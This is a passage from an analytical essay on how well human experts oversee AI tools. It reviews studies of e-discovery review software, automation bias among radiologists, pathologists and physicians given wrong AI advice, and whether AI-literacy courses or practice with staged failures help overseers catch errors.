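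Some of the tool's errors did follow a pattern that a user could see. The tool sorted documents into grades, and it reached 88% recall only if those it rated "marginal" counted as relevant. Of the documents that either the tool or the expert marked relevant, the share that both marked relevant rose from 28% to 42% when only the tool's "responsive" and "highly responsive" grades counted. Many of its false alarms were therefore probably among the marginal documents, and a lawyer could start checking there. The tool missed only nine of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample, too few to show what kinds of document it tends to miss.

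The same study shows that a check can miss errors when it samples the wrong documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the team using Relativity's older feedback-trained tool sampled the documents it had set aside and reported a recall of 100%, but the expert's random sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

The software had found most of the missing documents, but the junior reviewers had rejected them. By Cormack and Grossman's figures, only two of the 73 documents the expert judged relevant were among those the software had set aside. Sampling the set-aside documents showed roughly how well the software worked, but the team's result depended mostly on its reviewers. A blog post from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, lists other reasons such samples mislead, including changed instructions, reviewer turnover, and checkers who know that every document in the sample has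 already been judged irrelevant.

The expert changed some of his own judgements when he saw the AI's reasoning, so they were not a fixed standard. After the blind review, the researchers showed him the reasoning on 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron calculates that, if the changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents.

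Keeling presents this as a benefit of using AI alongside an expert. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the AI's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive. The researchers also didn't test whether the AI could talk the expert out of a correct decision. Both readings fit the evidence. Either way, some apparent errors by the tool are errors by the person checking it, which complicates a lawyer's attempt to learn where the tool makes mistakes.

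### When past behaviour is a poor guide

A record of past errors is least useful for rare types of document. If a tool mislabels one in seven letters from foreign regulators, it has about a 5% chance of labeling twenty in a row correctly. A lawyer who has checked twenty such letters without finding an error can't rule out a serious weakness, and a single case may not contain many more of them.

Changes in the data can also make a rule that seems correct fail. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly while holding a theory that matched the real algorithm poorly or not at all. Many people who saw posts ranked by likes thought that views or replies also counted. Their predictions worked because posts with many likes usually have many views. Similarly, a lawyer may believe that a tool handles chat messages badly when its real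 weakness is misspelled words. That belief will be useful while most of the misspellings are in chat messages, but it will fail if the next client misspells more words in emails.

Software updates can do more harm, because the overseer may not know the tool has changed. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 documents, all in chat messages, and the lawyer catches them by reading every chat message. The vendor then releases a better version that makes only 60 errors, all in emails. If the lawyer keeps checking only the chat messages, the number of uncaught errors rises from zero to 60. Bansal and colleagues report that a companion experiment found that people can do worse with a more accurate AI if the update introduces errors where they had learned to trust it.

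Different models can have very different error patterns on the same work. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problems that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who switched to the newer model would have to relearn where it makes mistakes, and knowing its one error-prone problem type would help them anticipate a smaller share of its errors.

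Some errors have no simple pattern. Reviewers' inconsistency adds to the problem, even when the only reviewer is a single expert. Cormack and Grossman cite a study in which an archivist judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he put in a category at least once, he put between 60% and 81% there both times. When errors are this scattered, an overseer can measure how often they occur but can't learn where to look. The overseer can then only read more documents, run a second search by a different method, or accept the error rate.

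### Where technical understanding could help

Technical understanding, unlike experience, lets a user reason about new conditions before seeing any errors in them. Cormack and Grossman, for example, warn that the opioid study's results may not apply to less publicised matters, because the opioid litigation attracted a great deal of press coverage and commentary. Someone who knows that language models learn from large amounts of public text can see why this matters, since the model may already have been trained on text about the companies and events in the case. A lawyer using the same tool on a confidential commercial dispute therefore has a reason to test it again, even if its record is excellent.

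One fact about the mechanism can sometimes make a confusing tool predictable. Popowski and colleagues point out that some simple algorithms are hard to predict only because people don't think of the right idea. Participants whose theory fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of its rankings correctly. Most people could probably have predicted the comma ranking if someone had mentioned commas, though the researchers did not test this. An explanation would probably have helped much less with algorithms that combined several unrelated measures in a complicated formula, because people would have struggled to apply it.

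Users who predict a tool's mistakes from how it works can also be wrong. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied WordBot, an AI that gives one-word hints while a person tries to guess the target word. WordBot could draw on a database of common-sense facts, including that Paris is the capital of France. A user who knew this would expect good hints about Paris, but WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers examined WordBot's output and found that 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% for food.

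Gero and colleagues also had 89 Mechanical Turk workers play the game. Players who were familiar with machine learning did not win more often, and people who played ten rounds did not describe WordBot differently from people who played five. Nobody taught the players how WordBot worked, so the study is better evidence about general technical knowledge than about knowledge of a particular tool.

A lawyer can avoid WordBot's trap by testing each inference they draw from how the tool works. In the secret commercial dispute, the lawyer would label a few hundred documents by hand before relying on the tool, including some about products or people that have never appeared in public. The lawyer could use their knowledge of how language models learn to choose which documents to include, but would need the labels to find out how many of them the tool gets wrong.

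## Whether domain expertise makes up for not knowing the tool

An experienced lawyer might say that she doesn't need to understand the algorithm. If she can read a document and judge whether it is relevant, she will notice when the tool has labelled it wrongly, just as a partner can correct a junior's draft without knowing how the junior wrote it. She is disputing the third premise of the argument for understanding the algorithm, that knowing where to expect errors takes knowledge of the tool as well as the domain. If her objection is right, organisations should pick skilled overseers and needn't teach them much about the software.

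If domain expertise makes up for not knowing the tool, wrong advice should do little harm to people who are good at the work. Medical researchers have tested this by giving wrong advice to doctors with different amounts of experience.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually supplied by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

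| Radiologists | Experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 least experienced | 0 to 2 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | about 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 most experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and experience figures come from a news report, *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023). Someone with 13 months' practice is hardly the kind of expert the objection is about, so only the five radiologists in the last row test it fairly. They resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that the effect on highly experienced readers was surprising.

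The experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggestions caused. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the suggestions had a far higher error rate than systems now in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

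The radiologists also had misleading information about the tool. It was right on the first ten mammograms, but a system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row. They therefore had good reason to think it was better than it was, and their later mistakes could reflect this false expectation as well as limited skill.

### False alarms and missed findings

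The most experienced readers did much better in a test of a real product. In a study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. The group consisted of three residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial tool's markings and once without. The researchers chose the scans so that the tool raised a false alarm on half of them.

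Without the tool, the residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. With the tool, they were certain in 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The middle group's number of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change that was not statistically significant. The neuroradiologists' number was 19 both times.

This supports the objection, although three people are too few to show that neuroradiologists are generally immune. The study also didn't test aneurysms the tool had missed. Many of the readers weren't worried about those, because they assumed a commercial product must have been designed to miss very little. Knowing about arteries doesn't help anyone check that assumption, because it is about how the tool behaves.

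Experts may also judge a tool's output correctly and still not take the right action. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the tool's findings, even when they doubted them.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested whether readers catch cancers that an AI tool misses. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Readers found a median of 71% of the missed cancers without the tool and 39% with it. They did better on the false alarms with the tool, correctly clearing 39% of those mammograms, up from 21% without it.

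Both changes mean that readers judged fewer mammograms suspicious the second time. Since everyone read without AI first, they might have become more reluctant to call a mammogram suspicious even without the tool. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the tool was wrong, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Hall also notes that these experienced readers had little practice with AI, so the study does not show how people who knew the tool well would have done.

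### Radiography, pathology and autism

Three more studies compared people with different levels of expertise as they used working AI systems. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied radiographers, who take X-rays. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) studied pathologists grading biopsies of the larynx. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians whether they would refer a child for an autism evaluation.

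| Field | Participants | Cases | How often the AI was wrong | Less experienced people, given wrong advice | More experienced people, given wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | 54 students, 40 qualified radiographers | 21 examinations, three per person | 9 of 21 | Accuracy fell by 9.6 points | Accuracy fell by 4.3 points |
| Pathology | 8 pathologists | 115 slides, each read with and without AI | 41 of 115 | Sometimes mistook cancer for a mild change or normal tissue | Made less serious mistakes |
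| Autism | 10 trainees, 11 fully trained clinicians | 8 records, four per person | 2 of 8, by design | 0 of 4 decisions correct | 4 of 6 decisions correct |

Expertise seems to have limited the damage in each field, but the evidence is weak. The radiographers viewed the images on their own devices, often phones. Rainey and colleagues reported a statistically significant change in accuracy when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong. The autism result is based on ten decisions, and in one of the two cases the researchers had accidentally left the correct diagnosis in the notes.

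In the radiography study, before seeing any advice, the qualified radiographers were right 69% of the time on the examinations that the AI got wrong, but only 51% of the time on those it got right. The AI's errors were therefore not concentrated in the cases that the radiographers found difficult. With only 21 examinations this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that experts who double-check only the cases that look hard could miss errors by the AI.

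In the pathology study, the AI raised the overall share of cancers that pathologists identified from 83% to 89%. The 19 times that a pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer all involved the same six slides, and pathologists had diagnosed four of those slides correctly without the AI. The AI had marked its confidence as low on all six, but the less experienced pathologists accepted its answers anyway, although everyone had received a tutorial and a written guide.

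Another problem is that an expert who ignores a tool avoids its errors but also gains nothing from it. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians were right in 67% of their decisions when the advice was wrong and 56% when it was right. Good advice apparently did not help them, though the numbers are small.

Results across medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of published studies, found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two.

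### What the experiments leave open

Expertise often reduces the harm of wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it. These experiments can't show whether knowing the tool would remove the remaining harm, because they did not vary what people knew about it. Kim and colleagues showed all nine readers the same five correct examples. None of the clinicians in the autism study knew the system or had any formal education in AI. The mammography experiment had no algorithm to understand.

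Dratsch suggested to RSNA that teaching users about a system's reasoning could be a safeguard, but the experiment did not test this. A proper test would give some experts a record of the tool's errors, teach others how it works, and tell a third group nothing.

Ignorance of the algorithm may not explain most of the remaining harm. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors may simply tend to accept confident advice when they are unsure. In another trial, wrong advice misled physicians who had all completed a course in AI, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

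The experience groups also differed in more than skill. Senior doctors are older, more confident and more used to disagreeing with colleagues, and any of these could help them reject wrong advice. The AI's frequent errors make the results even harder to apply to practice. Radiographers' and students' trust in the AI fell during the study, which suggests they noticed it was unreliable. Users of a tool that errs once in a hundred cases would see fewer wrong answers but have less reason to be on guard.

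### When an answer is cheap to check

How well expertise replaces knowledge of the tool probably depends on how much work it takes to check an answer. Sánchez suggests that differences in this work may explain why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than others, but this explanation is untested.

Doctors can easily check the software's output during a colonoscopy, because it marks a possible growth on the screen and they look at that spot. In a trial with 685 patients, using the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. The false alarms in the aneurysm study were also easy to check. Most were normal loops or branches of an artery, which a neuroradiologist could recognise by examining the marked place.

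In document review, a lawyer can often check a "relevant" label easily, especially if the tool quotes the sentence it relied on. Domain expertise largely makes up for not knowing the tool in this case. A lawyer who knows the case and has the time and authority to correct the label does not need to know how the tool chose it.

### When checking means redoing the work

Other answers take as long to check as to produce. A pathologist can't confirm the grade of a biopsy without examining the slide, and a lawyer can't confirm that an email is privileged without working out who was advising whom about what. A radiologist also has to search the whole image to check a mammogram that the tool has not marked. This may be why the British readers coped with false alarms but not with missed cancers.

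Experts are most likely to depend on the tool when the work is hard. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) found in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* that pathologists working alone were right on 76% of the most difficult liver cancer cases. With an AI model's help, they were right on 95% of these cases when the model was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier cases, they were right on 92% alone, 98% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. Some of the drop may be because the cases the model got wrong were also harder for people, but even specialists in the task did worse when the model was wrong.

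Experts can also fail to recognise good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complicated cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why access to the model helped so little, but the physicians may have been unable to tell when its answer was better than theirs without solving the case again.

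The objection holds for these tasks only if the expert does the work independently. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to reach their own reading before opening the AI's. This is sensible but doesn't protect them completely. Participants in the radiography study judged each image first, but students still reported changing their minds 33% of the time after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and qualified radiographers 19% of the time.

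Redoing every case would also remove much of the reason for having the tool. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study spent 23% less time on each scan when they used one. An expert who can't redo every case has to choose which ones to redo, and knowing the tool's error boundary matters more for that choice than skill at the work itself. In the pathology study, for example, a pathologist who knew to re-examine every low-confidence slide would have looked again at all six cancers.

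Regular use of AI might also weaken the expertise that the objection relies on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or other changes at the clinics could explain the drop. If relying on AI caused it, a lawyer who has stopped reading documents unaided may also slowly lose the ability to correct an AI tool.

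### When nobody can check case by case

At one document a minute, a lawyer would need more than eight years of full-time work to read a million documents. She can use her expertise to judge only the documents she opens. Blair and Maron discovered that even skilled lawyers can badly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found.

Hospitals have had the same problem. Hundreds of them in the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors were experts in treating patients, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge how often the model was wrong.

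The objection fails in this third situation because the overseer needs evidence of how the tool performs across many cases, such as an elusion test, and skill at judging single cases cannot provide it. Expertise is still needed to judge correctly whether each sampled document is relevant. Pesapane recommends recording every disagreement with the AI, which would build up a useful local record over a year. In a document search, however, that record would include only documents that somebody had opened, so it could not replace a random sample of the rest.

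Experts mostly lack knowledge of how the tool behaves, but a fact about how it was built can also reveal a problem they would not see in individual cases. Sánchez describes an audit of an algorithm that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor reviewing one selected patient at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem, but would have had a reason to compare the groups if they had asked what the algorithm was trained to predict, even without knowing how it calculated its predictions.

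## What training programmes change

Domain experts miss some of a tool's errors even with their expertise, so organisations often train them to catch the rest. Training doesn't always work. The pathologists who accepted an AI's low-confidence answers had all received a tutorial and a written guide. Many trials also don't show whether trained users rejected more of a tool's right outputs as well as more of its wrong ones.

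### What the courses contain

AI-literacy training is about AI in general, so a lawyer could complete it without seeing the review tool she will supervise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a single lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, followed by a practice case with a chatbot.

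*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes tool-specific training for 20 pathologists, who read a set of slides before working with an AI assistant that grades prostate cancer. The slides explained what data the developers had used to train the assistant, who had labelled that data, and what information the assistant did and did not receive about each patient. They also covered where the assistant did better or worse than general pathologists, and suggested ways of working with it. The pathologists then received a short summary each week of the eight-week study.

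Cai's team had chosen these subjects by asking pathologists. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 of them before, during and after they saw the AI's predictions. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to understand the AI's known strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view (for instance, whether it leans towards severe grades) and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this to seeking a second opinion from a colleague, whose standards they would also want to know.

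Most of that list is behavioural understanding, and the rest is a few facts about how the developers built the tool. But the interviews show what experts think would help them, which may differ from what actually helps.

### Trials with AI-trained doctors

A research group in Lahore has run three randomised trials with doctors who had already taken AI training. One tested whether wrong advice would still mislead doctors who had taken the 20-hour course. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, as MedPath reproduces it, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able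 to identify them.

Three graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the flawed advice probably lowered the scores of doctors who read it by more than the group averages indicate.

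The doctors resisted many of the errors. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time overall, compared with 90.5% in the group with sound advice. If they did as well as that group on the three cases without planted errors, they were right about 62% of the time on the cases with planted errors.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the damage, or they might have lost 14 or fewer, in which case it didn't help. The trial does show that doctors remain susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, so a certificate isn't proof of good oversight.

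Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu raise the different objection that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. The experiment described earlier supports them, since the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians attributed it to an AI or a human expert. If they are right, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for what happened to the doctors, and a course about AI may not be the right remedy. Doctors might benefit more from practice in reaching their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's.

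The objection matters less to someone deciding whether a trained doctor can safely supervise the tool. That person needs to know how many errors get through, and the trial gives some idea of that, whatever the psychological cause. Researchers could test the objection directly by adding a group that reads the same flawed text under a colleague's name.

In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the group randomly gave some of 60 trained doctors access to a language model and left the rest with conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained users did not get its full benefit.

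Some researchers credit the training for this large gain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help doctors more when access comes with AI-literacy training. By contrast, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference in the American trial described earlier (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*).

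The comparison between the two trials is weak evidence that training makes the model more useful. Doctors with a model scored about the same in both, 71% in Pakistan and 76% in the United States, while doctors without one scored 43% and 74%. The larger gain in Pakistan therefore comes from the low scores of the unassisted doctors, who had also taken the training. Different cases, graders or working conditions could explain those scores. Testing the effect of training would require giving the model to trained and untrained doctors from the same hospitals.

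The group's most recent trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested an addition to training. Seventy-two trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the output of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

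Both groups were trained, so the signals gave the doctors something their training had not. The course had taught them to evaluate output critically, but it could not have taught them which of the six recommendations to doubt. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. The 7.6-point gain is an average across sound and flawed recommendations, so on its own it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more bad advice, trusted good advice more, or both.

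Warning signals don't always work, even for people who can interpret them. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed a wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task unaided and had the expertise to understand the information they saw, which indicated very low confidence. A red light may be easier to act on than technical information about confidence, but no trial has compared the two in the same doctors.

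OpenAI has since replaced both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1. This affects the Lahore results less than most studies of AI, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. However, newer models may make errors in fewer than half of cases, and doctors who see errors less often may check less carefully.

### Knowing more about AI without catching more errors

Hayden and colleagues' students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they consulted a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. All the students had heard the lecture on the limitations of AI, so the study can't measure how much the lecture helped, but it does suggest that this difficulty remained afterwards.

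Questionnaires can make a literacy course look more useful for oversight than it is. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how a language model learns scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. Their scores rose significantly on understanding AI concepts and even on programming AI, but not on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them, which is probably the most useful of these skills for someone who has to judge its advice.

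Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cite a review that found 16 AI-literacy scales. Only three tested what people could do, and the others asked people to rate themselves. Peh and colleagues also point out that knowing that language models invent facts is different from catching an invented fact in one's own work under time pressure. An employer who evaluates a literacy course by questionnaire could easily confuse the two.

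Researchers can instead test whether literacy training changes behaviour. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) measured how much people relied on a model. To do the same for professionals, researchers would give them real work with a tool that sometimes errs and compare them with a group that had not taken the training.

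### Practising with a tool that fails

Tool-specific training helps most clearly when it lets people experience the tool's failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything themselves by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

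Students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. At the start of a second session, they learned to use the aid and were all told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid worked on all ten practice faults. For the others, it silently missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had failed to notice.

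The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during practice. The second group had also checked the system more often when no alarm was sounding, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

Two staged failures had a large effect, though only 23 students took part. The result also suggests a limit to general instruction about AI. The warning that the aid could fail was true and came just before the work began, yet it left most of the students unprepared. An AI literacy course that teaches lawyers that software makes mistakes gives them roughly the same warning, but weeks or months before the work.

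Practice did not reduce a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully, but apparently did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the tool performs.

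Document-review software can label an irrelevant document relevant, which is like a wrong diagnosis, or set aside a relevant one, which is like a missed alarm. A training exercise that shows lawyers only the first kind of error may teach them to check the "relevant" labels more carefully but still leave them too confident about the documents nobody opens. Trainers could plant some relevant documents in the set-aside pile and reveal them at the end.

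The students who had only heard a warning caught up after one real failure. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of them overlooked it, compared with 18% of the group with practice. They learned from the first miss because a simulated cabin running out of oxygen is hard to ignore. Lawyers would seldom learn this way, because a missed document usually causes no visible trouble, so they have more to gain from staged failures.

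In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used the same simulation with 88 students to test how long the effect of a failure lasts. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. After another five or twenty correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted this later error, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those with an early failure looked at 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis and the others at 92%, a difference that persisted throughout.

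Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken it in. Training that increases the number of checks may therefore achieve less than one would expect from the click log. Similarly, a lawyer can open every document in a sample and still confirm each label by habit.

Practice with failures substantially reduced errors in both experiments, but some students in each still made them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey later wrote with Raja Parasuraman, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments seem to contradict this, mostly because "prevented" can be read to mean reduced as well as eliminated.

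### When practice only makes people suspicious

A similar exercise failed when people had no good way to check the AI. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged each review alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, which came with ten influential words highlighted. Some also practised "debugging" the AI on eight reviews. They corrected the highlighted words, said whether the AI was right, and immediately learned what they had missed.

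He and colleagues expected the practice to show people when to trust the AI. Instead, people underestimated its accuracy and relied on it less, and they got no better at choosing when to rely on it. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses so early discouraged people from relying on it.

The practice set probably contributed. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, and nobody had told participants how accurate it was in general, so they had reason to think it was little better than chance. Trainers who use many errors in a lesson because errors are instructive should also say how rare they are in normal use.

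How much practice with failures helps may also depend on how easily people can check the AI's answer. The students on the simulated spacecraft could check a diagnosis by looking at the tanks, so their extra suspicion led to useful checks. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so someone who distrusts the AI's answer has only their own weak judgement to rely on. If so, practice with failures should help a lawyer most with labels that a quick reading can settle, and least with hard questions of privilege, where the lawyer may be no more reliable than the tool.

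### Teaching the tool's patterns

A trainer can teach people a pattern directly instead of showing them failures and hoping they notice it. For *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) built short tutorials from the behaviour of a classifier that was about 86% accurate on the same fake-review task. Some listed rules, for example that fake reviews use more superlatives. Others showed ten reviews with the words that had most influenced the classifier. The title refers to one of the patterns taught, that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

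The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or to none, then asked them to judge 20 reviews without the AI. Every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, reaching about 60% accuracy, but only two of the five differences were statistically significant. The most elaborate tutorial, which combined the rules with carefully chosen examples, did not produce a statistically significant improvement, although 90% of the people who took it called it useful. Good feedback on a course may therefore not mean that it improved performance.

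The test measured people's own ability to spot fakes, so it provides little evidence about whether they would catch the classifier's mistakes. The tutorial would have prepared them poorly for that anyway, because the classifier had labelled all ten selected examples correctly and people who studied them learned how it succeeds. Lai and colleagues had hoped that people would also notice which of the classifier's patterns were spurious.

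Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake review, and several just memorised the words. One said, "Chicago is deceptive". Someone who knows why fake reviewers name the city can judge when the rule will fail, for example in a genuine review by a tourist who was excited to visit Chicago. An explanation of the classifier's mathematics would not supply that reason, because it concerns how people write.

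Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people when to use an AI and when to ignore it. Their software compared the AI's answers with those of people working alone, found groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and had a language model describe each group in words. New users then practised on examples from each group and learned a rule for using the AI in such cases. One task was to say whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model.

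| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, taught the rules first | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, shown a recommendation on each item instead | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Teaching people the rules raised their accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant difference, and they also answered faster. It had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think people already had most of the guidance they needed on those questions, because the AI was much better at them than the participants were and its explanations often expressed uncertainty.

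Some of the gain on the traffic lights could come from practice with blurred photographs. To rule this out, the researchers gave another group a simpler version of the training, with cases chosen by a different method. That group reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. But by a standard calculation from the published figures, it was not significantly worse than the first group's 82.6% either, so it is unclear how much the rules themselves contributed.

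Telling people the rule also seems to work better than leaving them to find it. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did well or badly. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and those who wrote accurate ones performed significantly better afterwards.

Cai and colleagues found that doctors need even more help to act on facts about a tool. The pathologists could not do much with precision and recall, partly because they did not know their own error rates on the same kinds of cases. The instruction on the slide they later called the most useful started from their own opinion. If they were unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2, and the assistant's answer was 1, they should consider that answer carefully, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high.

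The equivalent for a lawyer might be "If you think a message is too casual to be relevant and the tool disagrees, read it again." Writing such an instruction requires data on both the lawyers' errors and the tool's, which few firms are likely to have collected. The assistant improved the pathologists' grading, but they all saw the slides, so nobody knows how well they would have done without the slides.

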